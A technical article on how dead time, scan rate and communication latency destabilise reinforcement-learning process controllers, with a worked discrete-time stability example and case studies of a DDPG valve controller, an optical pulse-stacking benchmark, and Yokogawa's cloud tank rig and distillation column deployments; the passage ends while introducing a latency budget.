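# How dead time, sampling rate and communication latency affect learned process controllers

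## Where delay arises in a control loop and why it causes oscillation

Process control keeps physical quantities in a plant, such as the temperature of a reactor or the level in a tank, close to chosen targets. A controller reads a measurement, calculates its difference from the target (the setpoint), called the error, and adjusts a valve, pump or heater. The quantity changes, the controller reads it again, and the cycle, called a control loop, repeats. The standard industrial controller is the PID controller, which acts on the present error, the integral of past error and the error's rate of change. Many plants switch off the rate-of-change term, which leaves a PI controller. Both usually run on a distributed control system (DCS), the networked computers that operate a plant's control loops.

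Over the past decade researchers have also produced controllers by reinforcement learning. A program tries out actions, usually on a simulated process, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts a neural network to increase that reward. The trained network is a policy, a function that turns measurements into a control action. Training fits the policy to everything about the simulated process, including its timing: how long the process takes to respond, how often the policy acts, and how old its measurements are. A real plant seldom has exactly the same timing. This timing mismatch can make a policy that did well in simulation overshoot, oscillate or become unstable. An obvious precaution is to vary the delays during training, but how much this helps depends on where delays come from and how they affect a feedback loop.

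### From the sensor to the valve and back

Measurement lag is the delay or smoothing that a sensor, filter or analyser adds to a signal. A thermometer in a protective sleeve warms up gradually, and a filter that smooths out noise slows the signal further. A gas chromatograph, which separates a sample into its components, takes several minutes to analyse each sample and gives a result only at the end. For analysers like this, Gregory McMillan's *The Importance of Minimizing Dead Time in Process Automation* puts the delay at one and a half cycles, plus the time the sample takes to travel to the instrument. The result arrives a full cycle after the sample, and a change in the process waits on average half a cycle for the next sample. A chromatograph with a five-minute cycle therefore adds seven and a half minutes, before travel time.

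Next the DCS has to read the signal. Its scan rate is how often it reads its inputs and writes its outputs. *Tuning and Control Loop Performance* (McMillan, 2015) gives typical scan times of half a second for a liquid flow, five seconds for the temperature of a liquid reactor and ten seconds for a distillation column. A change can occur at any point between two scans, so on average it waits half the scan time before it is read. This delay is easy to miss in simulator tests because, as McMillan warns, it does not appear if the simulated disturbance always arrives just before a reading.

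If the policy runs outside the DCS, on a server in the plant or in a distant data centre, the measurement has to travel there and the command has to travel back. Their total travel time is the communication latency. It varies with network traffic, and variation in a delay from one step to the next is called jitter (the word also covers variation in how regularly the controller acts). *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) points out that computing the action also takes time, and that a large neural network takes longer. The time between two successive actions is the control interval, which can be far longer than the scan. A policy that acts once a minute holds each command for sixty seconds, even if the DCS reads the sensors every second.

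The command goes out at the next output scan and reaches the valve, where friction can prevent movement until the change in the command exceeds some threshold. McMillan computes the resulting delay as the threshold divided by the speed at which the controller's output is changing. With a threshold of 0.5% of travel and an output changing at 0.1% a second, the valve stands still for five seconds. A gentler controller makes this delay longer because its output takes more time to cross the threshold.

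The process itself also adds delay. In an example from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), material flowing at 2 metres a second through a 100-metre pipe takes 50 seconds to reach the far end, and a sensor there cannot detect a change made at the inlet until then. This delay is called dead time, the time after a control action during which the measured variable does not respond at all. For transport, it equals volume divided by flow, as Control Global's *Deadtime Dominance* notes, so halving a plant's throughput doubles the dead time of its pipes.

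McMillan defines a loop's total dead time as the sum of the delays met on one complete trip around it, from any starting point, including the smaller lags, which act approximately like dead time. A second of network latency therefore harms stability as much as a second of valve delay. Their effect depends on their size relative to the rest of the loop. Control Global's *Deadtime, the Simple Easy Key to Better Control* (2017) recommends, as a rule of thumb, keeping update and filter times together under 20% of the total dead time.

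On hydrodesulphurisation units, which strip sulphur from oil products, around 90 minutes usually pass between a new setpoint for the reactor temperature and the resulting change in sulphur content, according to King's *Practical Process Control Part 28*. A few seconds of network latency are negligible in such a loop but would dominate in a flow loop that settles within seconds. Dead time can also vary within a single plant. In a question-and-answer column that McMillan runs for the International Society of Automation, the engineer Erik Cornelsen described an extrusion line whose thickness gauge sits hundreds of metres downstream of the machine, with a dead time of four to eight minutes depending on line speed.

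### A process in three numbers

Control engineers usually compress a loop like this into a first-order-plus-dead-time model:

K·exp(−θs) / (τs + 1)

The letter s comes from the Laplace transform, which turns differential equations into algebra. In the time domain, the model is τ·dy/dt = −y(t) + K·u(t − θ), where u is the controller's output, y is the measured variable and K is the process gain. If the controller moves its output by one unit and holds it there, y stays constant for the dead time θ. It then covers 63% of its final change within one time constant τ and settles K units from where it started.

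The ratio of the time constant τ to the dead time θ largely determines how hard a loop is to control. A controller's gain is how strongly it reacts to a given error, and according to McMillan, the largest usable gain is roughly proportional to τ/θ. King says that avoiding oscillation requires cutting the gain by about 50% when the dead time is half the time constant, and by 90% once the dead time exceeds the time constant. A loop with half the gain takes about twice as long to remove a disturbance.

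### How a correction turns into an oscillation

A feedback controller acts to reduce error. When the loop contains delay, each correction is based on an earlier error, which may have changed sign by the time the correction takes effect. The correction then increases the error.

Dead time does more damage than an ordinary lag because the phase shift it causes has no upper limit. When the error oscillates like a sine wave, the controller opposes it, which amounts to a shift of half a cycle, or 180 degrees. If the rest of the loop shifts the wave by another 180 degrees, the correction arrives in step with the error, and the loop sustains its own oscillation provided that the signal returns at least as large as it started. A first-order lag can never shift a wave by more than 90 degrees. The shift from dead time keeps growing with frequency because, as the engineering site Instrumentation Tools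 explains, a given dead time takes up a larger fraction of a faster wave's cycle. Any loop with dead time therefore has a frequency at which the correction comes back in step, and only a low enough gain keeps the oscillation from growing. McMillan remarks that without dead time, the gain could be infinite.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let y be the deviation from the setpoint, and let it follow

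y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + 0.1·u(k−d)

where k counts control steps and d is the number of steps of added delay. This is the three-number model in discrete time, with K = 1 and a time constant of about 9.5 steps. The controller is the simplest possible one, u(k) = −G·y(k), with gain G.

With d = 0, substitution gives y(k+1) = (0.9 − 0.1G)·y(k). The deviation dies out if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, which allows any positive G below 19. For d = 1, solutions of the form z^k satisfy z² − 0.9z + 0.1G = 0, and the deviation dies out if both roots are smaller than one in absolute value. The product of the roots is 0.1G, and complex roots have equal absolute values, so both reach one at G = 10. For d = 2, the equation becomes z³ − 0.9z² + 0.1G = 0. The standard stability test for a cubic then reduces to (0.1G)² + 0.9·(0.1G) < 1, which limits G to about 6.5. A delay of two steps, about a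 fifth of the time constant, therefore reduces the maximum gain by about two thirds.

| Timing | Largest stable G | What happens at G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 19 | Each step removes 90% of the deviation |
| One step of delay | 10 | Oscillation with a period of six steps, shrinking about 11% a step |
| Two steps of delay | about 6.5 | Oscillation with a period near nine steps, growing about 6% a step |
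| No added delay, control interval three times as long | about 6.4 | The deviation changes sign at every action and grows 44% each time |

With G = 8 and no delay, a disturbance that pushes y to 1 shrinks to 0.1 after one step and 0.01 after two. With d = 2, y is still 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two, because no correction has arrived yet. The first correction brings y to −0.07 at step 3, almost on target, but two more corrections, computed when y was still high, have yet to take effect. They drive y down to −1.35 at step 5. The controller's response to that is also late, and y climbs to 1.74 at step 10 and falls to −2.34 at step 14. In a real plant the valve would soon reach its end stops and the oscillation would stop growing, but the valve would keep moving from one limit to the other.

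The controller holds its output constant between actions, which adds about half a step of delay on average. The dead time of this loop is therefore roughly 2.5 steps, and the oscillation period is about 3.5 dead times. This fits field experience. Control Global tells engineers to suspect that the gain is too high when a loop that is quiet under manual control starts to oscillate in automatic with a period of three to four dead times.

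In the last row of the table, no delay is added, but the controller acts only on every third step and holds its output in between. Over three steps the process follows y(k+3) = 0.729·y(k) + 0.271·u(k), so the loop is stable only while 0.271·G stays below 1.729, or G below about 6.4. A gain of 8 also makes this loop unstable, because each action lasts three times as long as the actions that gain was suited to. The half-interval rule, which treats the average wait of 1.5 steps as pure dead time, would wrongly permit a gain above 10.

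### Why training leaves a policy exposed

In the example, G was a free choice. Reinforcement learning chooses G to maximize reward. If the controller is trained with d = 0 and the reward is −y², the best gain is exactly 9, because 0.9 − 0.1·9 = 0 and a single action removes the whole deviation. That gain is unstable once d reaches 2. A small penalty on u², with a weight of about 0.0014, lowers the best gain to 8, the value in the table, which is also unstable at d = 2.

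The training worked as intended. A gain of 4 would have earned less reward than a gain of 9, and its extra tolerance for delay would have earned nothing because no delay occurred during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) states formally that minimizing a cost on a delay-free training model does not by itself guarantee stability once the policy runs on the real process.

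Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020) note in *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* that researchers test most algorithms in turn-based simulators, where choosing an action and carrying it out take no time. Liotet adds that simulations commonly leave out sensor and actuator delays, and gives this as one reason performance can drop on the real system.

Established tuning rules for PI controllers include some margin for longer dead time. Control Engineering's *How to control processes with large dead times* shows a PI controller tuned for a process that is almost pure dead time. The loop reaches the edge of instability only when the dead time grows to about 2.4 times the value used for tuning, and the article calls a safety factor of two reasonable. Such a controller, tuned for a dead time of four minutes on the extrusion line, would remain stable at eight minutes,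 but only narrowly.

A learned policy can end up with a comparable margin, because a heavy penalty on valve movement lowers the effective gain, and noise in the training measurements may do the same. But the margin is then a by-product of settings chosen for other reasons, and nobody knows its size until they test it. A neural network also has no single G. Its effective gain can differ between operating points, so a policy may be stable near the setpoint and unstable further away.

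### Putting the pending actions into the state

Delay causes problems for ordinary reinforcement learning even when it is known in advance and present during training. The theory assumes that the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. This is the Markov property, and a problem that has it is a Markov decision process. Delay breaks this property because earlier actions may not have taken effect yet. In the example with d = 2, y can be 0.5 both when strong corrections are on their way and when none are. The two cases need different actions, but the controller cannot tell them apart from y alone.

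An augmented state gives the policy the missing information by combining the latest measurement with the recent actions whose effects are not yet visible. For a delay of n steps, it is (s, a₁, …, aₙ). At each step, the process executes the oldest pending action and the new action joins the end of the queue. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy acting without delay on this enlarged process generates the same chain of states and rewards as the same policy acting on the original process with an n-step delay. A problem with a fixed delay therefore becomes an ordinary decision problem that standard algorithms can handle. Liotet traces this approach to Bertsekas (1987) for delayed actions and to Altman and Nain (1992) for delayed observations.

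A constant delay affects the policy in the same way whether the measurement or the command is late, because the time between measurement and action is the same. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) credits Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) with showing this equivalence.

In the example, the augmented state for d = 2 is y(k), u(k−1) and u(k−2), and it is enough to compute where y will be when the next action takes effect:

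y(k+2) = 0.81·y(k) + 0.09·u(k−2) + 0.1·u(k−1)

Setting u(k) = −G·y(k+2) restores the undelayed behaviour, two steps late. With G = 8 the disturbance now decays as 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.081, and the limit on G is 19 again. A policy trained on the augmented state can learn a formula of this kind from experience. The Smith predictor of classical control achieves a similar effect with an explicit process model.

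The disturbance still went uncorrected for two steps, which no policy can avoid. Liotet proves more generally that the longer the delay, the lower the best return any policy can reach.

The augmented state also makes training harder. If the controller can choose among ten valve positions, each step of delay multiplies the number of possible states by ten. With neural networks and continuous actions, each step adds only one input per valve, but a 90-minute dead time at a one-minute control interval still adds 90 inputs per valve. The reward is also delayed. In the formulation of *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), the reward at each step depends on the measured state and the oldest pending action, not on the action just chosen. The algorithm therefore has to learn over many steps which action earned which reward.

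### Learning with delay, and running with the wrong delay

Delay makes learning harder by hiding part of the state and postponing the reward. Separately, a mismatch between the plant's delay and the delay in training makes even a well-trained policy fail. The augmented state addresses the learning difficulty but not the mismatch, and it can make the mismatch more harmful. For example, when the predicting formula above, built for two steps of delay with G = 8, runs on a process with three, the loop oscillates and the swing grows by about 2.6% a step. With one step of delay, the loop is almost exactly on the edge of stability.

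Neural networks also face a simpler problem, which is that the length of their input depends on n. Chen and colleagues note that, without a separate model of the process, the policy must therefore learn again from scratch whenever the delay changes. Their method learns a model of the undelayed process and adds the queue of pending actions afterwards, so they can change n without retraining the model, provided the new value is known.

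Delay randomization addresses the mismatch between simulated and real delay. In each training run, the simulator draws the delay from a range, so the policy is trained on many delays before it controls the plant. Training maximizes the average reward over that range instead of the reward at one fixed delay.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026), a survey, sorts methods for handling delay into five families. Three are augmented states, recurrent policies (networks with an internal memory that can summarize past measurements and actions), and predictors and learned process models. Another is robust training, which includes delay randomization and training against deliberately hostile disturbances. The last is safe reinforcement learning, which puts explicit limits on what the policy may do, for instance through a filter that corrects unsafe actions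 before they reach the plant.

Alves Neto's comparison is a table of qualitative grades, such as "high" and "low", drawn from the literature rather than from a common experiment. Randomization scores well on ease of implementation and on scaling to large problems, but low on sample efficiency (it needs a lot of training data), and it only partly restores the Markov property. Of the five families, only safe reinforcement learning is graded as offering any safety guarantees. The survey recommends the augmented state or a simple recurrent policy for short, fixed and known delays, a predictor for long but regular delays, and randomization combined with memory for delays that vary unpredictably.

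The example shows why that advice includes memory. If d is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability during training, and the reward is still −y² and the controller still u = −G·y, the gain with the best average reward is about 3.3. This controller is stable up to d = 5 but not at d = 6. Because it uses one fixed gain for all three training delays, it removes only 43% of the deviation per step when there is no delay, whereas a gain of 9 would remove all of it. A policy with memory can compare its recent actions with the measurements that followed, infer the current delay, and act more strongly when the delay is short.

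## A learned valve controller whose ripples were traced to delay

In *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves*, Siraskar (2020) trained a policy on a loop much like the small numerical example, with one valve, one measured flow and a short dead time. He compared it with a PID controller on the same test bench in Simulink, a simulation program common in control engineering. The policy reached the setpoint faster, but the flow then rippled around the setpoint, which Siraskar attributed mainly to the dead time.

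### The test bench and the training

The process follows a first-order-plus-dead-time model with a gain of 3.8163, a time constant of 156.46 seconds and a dead time of 2.5 seconds. The dead time is only 1.6% of the time constant, so the process alone is easy to control, but friction in the valve makes the loop harder to control. The valve stays still until the command differs from its position by more than 8.4 units, the static friction. It then jumps and stops 3.524 units short of the command because of the dynamic friction. Its smallest movement is therefore about 4.9 units, which would eventually change the flow by 18.6 units if the valve stayed in its new position, a large change for a setpoint of 100.

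Siraskar trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two neural networks together. The actor turns measurements into a command, and the critic estimates the total future reward that will follow from that command. DDPG trains the critic on stored past trials, then adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate.

The actor received the flow, the error and the integral of the error. It did not receive its own recent commands or the valve's position, so it had no augmented state. The reward was the reciprocal of the error, with a fixed penalty for leaving the permitted flow range but none for moving the valve. An error of 0.1 gave about ten times the reward of an error of 1, which favours strong reactions close to the setpoint.

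Delay made training difficult. Siraskar ran 163 experiments, some of them 20,000 episodes long, and many produced no stable policy. Training settled quickly once the dead time was set to zero. Siraskar then raised the difficulty in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's network. The dead time went from 0.1 to 2.5 seconds and the friction from a tenth of its final value to all of it, over 8,430 episodes and 39 hours. The last stage ran for 2,000 episodes at the full dead time and friction. Unlike in delay randomization, each stage had a single fixed dead time.

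With a constant setpoint of 100, the PID controller overshot widely and settled in about 700 seconds, while the policy settled in about 220 seconds with hardly any overshoot. The PID controller's flow curve was smooth, but the policy's had what Siraskar calls tiny ripples.

The 700 seconds depend on how the PID controller was tuned. MATLAB's automatic tuner chose a proportional gain of 0.36. Ignoring friction, a purely proportional controller on this process starts to oscillate only at a gain of about 26, some seventy times higher. Tighter tuning might therefore have closed much of the gap, though friction would have limited how tight it could be.

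### Four combinations of dead time and friction

To find the cause of the ripples, Siraskar varied dead time and friction, setting each to either its default value or a hundredth of that.

| Dead time (s) | Static friction | Dynamic friction | Siraskar's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.084 | 0.0352 | Very smooth flow |
| 0.025 | 8.4 | 3.524 | No comment |
| 2.5 | 0.084 | 0.0352 | Ripples, attributed mainly to the dead time |
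| 2.5 | 8.4 | 3.524 | No separate comment; these are the settings of the original run, which rippled |

The third row is based on the assumption that Siraskar's plots follow the order of the design table. Siraskar concludes that reinforcement learning itself does not cause the ripples, because one run was smooth, and that dead time is the main cause, because another run rippled even with little friction.

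Those two runs differ only in dead time, so comparing them supports the claim that dead time matters when the valve moves freely. It does not show that dead time matters more than friction. The run with a short dead time and full friction would help settle that, but Siraskar does not discuss it, and does not quantify the ripples in any run. A full analysis would calculate the average effect of each factor and check whether it depends on the level of the other.

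Dead time probably contributes to the ripples in this loop. After the smallest possible valve movement, the flow starts to change by about 0.12 units a second. With a dead time of 2.5 seconds, the flow is already committed to a change of about 0.3 units before any measurement shows it. The reward at an error of 0.3 is a third of the reward at 0.1, so it favors another correction. Friction sets the minimum size of each jump, and the policy cannot see a jump's effect until the dead time has passed.

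The PID controller operated with the same dead time and friction, but its flow curve stayed smooth. Dead time alone is therefore not enough to cause the ripples. The controller must also react strongly to small errors, which this reward encourages.

Siraskar does not state whether one policy ran in all four combinations or each had its own, but the single 39-hour training schedule suggests one policy. If so, the high levels are the values of the last training stage, and the ripples reflect a weakness at the nominal delay rather than a timing mismatch. The other runs changed the plant after training, but only towards shorter dead time and less friction, so the experiment did not test a dead time longer than the one in training.

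If Siraskar trained a new policy for each combination, the comparison is weaker. DDPG results can vary considerably with the random seed, as Siraskar acknowledges, so one run per combination cannot separate the effect of the dead time from random variation between training runs.

The ripples' period would help identify their cause. An oscillation caused by too high a gain would have a period of about four dead times, which is around ten seconds here, or somewhat more once the control interval is included. A much longer period would suggest the slower cycle that friction and integral action can produce together. Siraskar does not discuss the period.

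Siraskar's stability analysis does not settle the matter either. Siraskar fits linear models to the policy and the plant and finds a gain margin of 10.9 decibels and a phase margin of 68 degrees, so the loop gain could rise about 3.5 times, or the signal could lag by another 68 degrees, before the loop sustained an oscillation. But in the published models the loop gain falls to one at about 0.003 radians a second, where 68 degrees corresponds to more than 400 seconds of extra delay. A loop that slow would also take much longer than 220 seconds to settle. The linear models therefore describe a slower loop than the one that rippled. Siraskar presents them as approximate and as a demonstration of the method.

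Wafi, Siami and Sznaier later tested real delay mismatch on this process in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning in Closed-Loop Systems with Time Delays*. They reused Siraskar's process values and the same type of friction model, with delays from 5 to 300 seconds. They report that a DDPG policy trained without any delay worked with delays up to about 20 seconds and did worse beyond that. Because this policy differs from Siraskar's, its limit is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 2.5 seconds is far from the point where control fails outright.

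### Filtering, wear and disturbances

Siraskar filtered the PID controller but not the policy, to show the policy's natural response. The filter acts only on the PID controller's rate-of-change term, and the tuner made the filtering so heavy that it almost switches that term off. This leaves essentially a PI controller with unfiltered proportional and integral terms. Its output is smooth mostly because its gain is low, rather than because of the filter.

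Filtering the policy's output with a 2.5-second time constant would smooth the commands, but it would add about as much delay as the process already has, and the sticking valve would also respond later. Siraskar suggests a low-pass filter for noise but would prefer a reward that discourages the rippling, because a filter slows the response.

The ripples matter because they could wear out the valve. Siraskar argues that the policy gives better process quality, while the PID controller puts less stress on the valve and makes it last longer. The wear claim is plausible, since a ripple with a ten-second period would put the valve through more than 8,000 cycles a day. But Siraskar infers the wear from the shape of the flow curves and doesn't report the number of valve reversals or the total distance the valve travelled.

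Siraskar also added strong noise at different points in the loop. When the noise was on the setpoint, the policy followed it closely and the PID controller hardly reacted. When the noise was on the command between controller and valve, the PID controller's flow lost its smoothness and the policy's flow did not change. Siraskar concludes that the PID controller rejects disturbances better overall, which fits the results for setpoint noise but not for command noise. A fast tracking controller should also be expected to follow a noisy setpoint.

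The policy tracked a setpoint curve not used in training more closely than the PID controller, which lagged visibly. The policy's response still had small ripples.

The policy did much worse on a different process, which had three lags of 1, 5 and 10 seconds instead of a single time constant of 156. The flow levelled off at about 35 and stayed there when Siraskar lowered the reference signal. The PID controller adjusted to the different levels, though with a considerable error. The process gain also fell from 3.8 to 1, so the valve had to open almost four times as far for the same flow. The last layer of the policy network limits the size of its command, which could explain why the flow rose no higher than 35 even if the change in timing had no effect.

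### A laser policy moved to longer delays

Abduweili and Liu (2022), in *An Optical Control Environment for Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, kept a policy fixed and increased the feedback delay, which Siraskar did not do. Their simulator models optical pulse stacking, which combines weak laser pulses into a powerful one. Adjustable optical paths hold back the earlier pulses so that they overlap with later ones and add up. With five stages, the system combines 32 pulses, and the policy adjusts five path settings to maximize the energy of the final pulse. The feedback delay is the time needed to detect the pulse, digitize the signal and compute the next adjustment, and is separate from the optical delays that the policy controls.

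Abduweili and Liu trained the policy with TD3, a refinement of DDPG that uses the lower of two critics' estimates. The feedback delay in training was 10 milliseconds. They used the simulator's hardest setting, where each run starts from a random state, vibration adds fast noise, and temperature drift slowly shifts the optical paths. They tested the trained policy at 1, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 times the training delay, up to one second. This range is realistic because, by their account, the optical hardware adds 0.1 to 1 second to each control step.

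At every delay the policy converged within 70 steps and kept the pulse power above 0.7, on a scale whose maximum is presumably 1, though the energy fell markedly as the delay grew. In the main benchmark, under the same difficult conditions, TD3 reached about 0.85 and the conventional method reached 0.51. The conventional method makes small random changes to the settings and keeps moving in directions that raise the energy. If the scales match, the learned policy did better at a hundred times its training delay than the conventional method did in the standard test.

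The valve study could not show such a gradual loss, because its dead time never exceeded the training value. But the laser experiment cannot show the oscillation that delay causes in a feedback loop, because Abuduweili and Liu did not actually hold back any measurement or command. They imitated the delay by adding random drift to the optical paths at each step, to represent how far the paths would move while the controller was waiting:

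next setting = current setting + action + D(δ)

Here D(δ) is the drift during a feedback delay of δ. Each action still takes full effect before the next measurement, so no earlier corrections are pending when the policy acts again. This assumption fits a controller that waits for each adjustment to finish before it measures. If several corrections overlap, a policy that tolerates this kind of drift could still become unstable.

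Abduweili and Liu also moved policies between the simulator's easy, medium and hard settings. Policies trained in the hard setting performed well in the easier ones, but policies trained in the easier settings performed worse in the harder ones. Because the simulator represents delay as extra noise, this suggests that training at a longer delay might help. But they did not train a policy at the longer delays, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost energy retraining would recover and how much any policy would lose to the extra drift.

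## A tank rig controlled from the cloud over 4G and 5G, and how plants connect learned controllers

Between April 2021 and April 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the mobile operator NTT DOCOMO tested a learned policy with real network delay. The policy ran in the cloud and controlled the water level in a three-tank training rig, over 4G and over 5G. In a joint release, Yokogawa (2022) and DOCOMO reported that the level overshot its target less over 5G, especially when the policy acted at short intervals, and that 5G could handle a control interval as short as 0.2 seconds. Both companies sell the technology they tested.

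### One trip around the loop

In this kind of rig, a pump lifts water from a reservoir into the top tank. The water runs down through the middle tank to the bottom tank and back to the reservoir. The aim is to hold the bottom tank at a set level. Opening a valve changes the flow into the top tank, but the bottom level responds only after the two upper tanks have begun to fill.

Each trip around the loop had five steps:

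1. Sensors on the rig passed their readings to an edge device, a small industrial computer next to the tanks.
2. The edge device sent the readings over DOCOMO's public 4G or 5G network to the cloud.
3. The policy worked out the state of the tanks from the readings and chose a value for the valve.
4. The cloud sent this value back over the mobile network.
5. The edge device passed it on to the valve, which moved.

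Communication latency comes from steps 2 and 4. When Yokogawa (2021) announced the project, it named this latency as a major obstacle to remote control. The plan was to use DOCOMO's cloud service, which can place servers close to the customer to shorten the data's trip. The only cloud on the equipment list for the finished test is Yokogawa's. If the policy ran there, part of the trip probably lay outside the mobile network and took about as long with 4G as with 5G.

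The number of valves is also unclear. The 2021 announcement mentions three valves when describing an earlier trial on a three-tank rig, while the 2022 release mentions a single water valve.

### How such a policy learns

The policy came from Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. FKDPP limits how much the policy can change at each update, which keeps learning stable when there is little data. It estimates the value of an action from its similarity to actions already tried, which it measures with a function called a kernel. "Factorial" means that it treats each valve as a separate factor, so it does not have to consider every combination of valve positions. FKDPP therefore needs few trials, which matters on real equipment, where each trial takes minutes.

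The companies do not say how they trained the policy for the cloud test. The nearest published account is *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* by Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020). They trained a policy on a real three-tank rig with KDPP, the predecessor of FKDPP, and ran it on a controller beside the tanks, without a mobile network. Every two seconds the policy changed the opening of one valve by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. The reward was highest when the bottom tank's level was 30%. Each trial started with that tank empty and lasted 200 steps, and training took 30 trials, or about four hours.

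The trained policy brought the level to within 5% of the target in 82 seconds with hardly any overshoot. A PID controller overshot and took 208 seconds. The comparison somewhat favors the policy, because Takami and colleagues tuned the PID controller with Ziegler and Nichols's 1942 method, which tends to produce a fast, oscillating response. Once the level settled, the PID controller kept it closer to the target, at an average of 29.96% against 31.36% for the policy.

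The number of readings per step also affected control. At each reading, the policy received the three tank levels, two flows and the valve position. With one reading per two-second step, it never held the level within the 5% band, and ten repetitions of the training gave widely different results. With four readings per step, half a second apart, it held the level within the band, and the ten repetitions gave nearly the same results. Unlike a single reading, four readings show how fast the levels are changing.

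The levels in the upper tanks also show how much water is on its way to the bottom one, so they provide some of the information an augmented state would. The readings don't show commands that are still travelling through a mobile network.

### Why the network mattered most at short control intervals

The companies published no latencies for the two networks and no figures for the overshoot. They also do not say how the loop behaved over 4G at 0.2 seconds. Still, the direction of their finding is as expected.

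If a network round trip takes half a second and the policy acts every two seconds, each command reaches the valve before the next reading leaves the rig. If the policy acts every 0.2 seconds, it chooses commands at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds before it receives a reading that shows the effect of any of them. A policy that moves the valve in steps, as the 2020 policy did, could command it to open three points further each time, nine in total, before a reading showed any movement.

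Latency also makes up a larger share of the delay when the control interval is short. Holding each command adds a delay of half the interval, which is 1 second at a 2-second interval and 0.1 seconds at a 0.2-second interval. Adding 0.1 seconds of latency increases the first delay by 10% and doubles the second.

But the size of the effect is puzzling because the tanks are slow. Suppose each tank has a time constant of 20 seconds, a guess that fits a rig that can settle in 82 seconds. A proportional controller on three such tanks starts to oscillate at a gain of 8. An extra 0.1 seconds of latency lowers that limit by about 1.5%, and an extra two seconds lowers it by about 22%. If 4G was only 0.1 seconds slower than 5G, the difference in overshoot should have been hard to see. Perhaps some 4G messages took much longer, or perhaps the policy reacted so strongly at the 0.2-second interval that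 it was already near the edge of stability. For example, if it used the same valve steps at that interval as at two seconds, it could move the valve ten times as fast.

Interpreting the result depends just as much on how the companies trained the policy. If they trained it without latency, the overshoot over 4G comes from a timing mismatch between training and deployment, and training on varied delays might have reduced it. If they trained a separate policy over each network, the extra overshoot is a normal effect of the longer delay, and better training can remove only part of it.

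Yokogawa (2023) later launched a commercial service that runs the learned policy on an edge controller at the plant, so the control loop does not include a trip to the cloud.

### A distillation column that responds slowly

Yokogawa's best-known use of FKDPP is on a much slower process, a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Yokogawa sponsored that coverage, which reports a talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura.

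The team trained the policy on a simulator of the column. Yokogawa's vice president Kenji Hasegawa said in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that this took about 30 trials. Engineers checked the policy's choices against past operating data and then against live data. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. After that, the policy controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) and JSR reported that all the product in that period met the specification and that operators basically only had to monitor.

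The six months in which operators typed in the recommendations were also an accidental test of delay. Reading, considering and entering a recommendation takes a person seconds at best and perhaps minutes, and the time varies. None of the accounts gives the operators' response times, but the team was satisfied enough with the column's behaviour to go on to direct control, so a network delay of a fraction of a second could hardly have mattered.

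ENEOS Materials formally adopted the policy in March 2023, after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS reported that the policy used 40% less steam than manual control and handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. In 2026 Sakura said the policy had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

The accounts differ on how well one model worked after changes to the plant. In the 2023 announcement, the companies say that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story with interviews at the plant, describes a new and more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. Neither account mentions whether the modifications changed the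 column's dead time, so it is unclear whether they tested the controller under a timing mismatch.

### How the policy reaches the valves

The policy sets the valve outputs itself instead of giving setpoints to PID controllers. Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa, one of FKDPP's inventors, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that it did this through the distributed control system (DCS). The connection uses OPC, a family of standards that lets programs from different makers read and write values in a control system. At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa's Exaopc package provides the OPC connection to the plant's CENTUM VP control system.

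*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes the general arrangement that Yokogawa now offers. The policy runs on a separate computer, the Control AI Station, which exchanges data with the DCS over OPC. The station sits just above the DCS, at "Level 2.5/3" of the plant's automation, where levels are numbered upward from the sensors and valves.

OPC standardizes data exchange but leaves much of the timing to each project. In *A Mini Review on the utilization of Reinforcement Learning with OPC UA*, Schindler, Uray and Huber (2023) found 17 papers that combined reinforcement learning with OPC UA, the newer version of the standard. Ten used it only to carry data, and five proposed a general way to connect a policy. They conclude that the field still lacks a standard interface for putting learned policies into plants with reasonable effort. Each team therefore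 has to decide how often to read the measurements and what the policy should do when one is missing.

Yokogawa and ENEOS do not give the policy's control interval in their accounts of the column, but the operators' 15 minutes at least indicates the time scale on which someone has to act.

### A latency budget

For a column with a time constant of 30 minutes and a dead time of five minutes, five extra seconds of latency lower the largest stable gain of a proportional controller by about 1.5%. This time constant and dead time are illustrative, since the companies have published neither for Yokkaichi. For a flow loop with a time constant of five seconds and a dead time of one second, the same latency lowers that gain limit by about 76%.

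A latency budget adds up every wait between a change at the sensor and the command at the valve. The budget below assumes a generic column with a policy running on a computer beside the DCS, and the ten-second DCS scan that McMillan gives as typical for distillation columns. The data link is based on Yokogawa's *Exapilot Smoothly Starts Up and Shuts Down the World's Biggest Experimental Distillation Unit*, which describes a plant data system that takes new values from a Yokogawa DCS every second. The tank test suggests that computing an action takes at most 0.2 seconds, because a slower policy could not have kept up.

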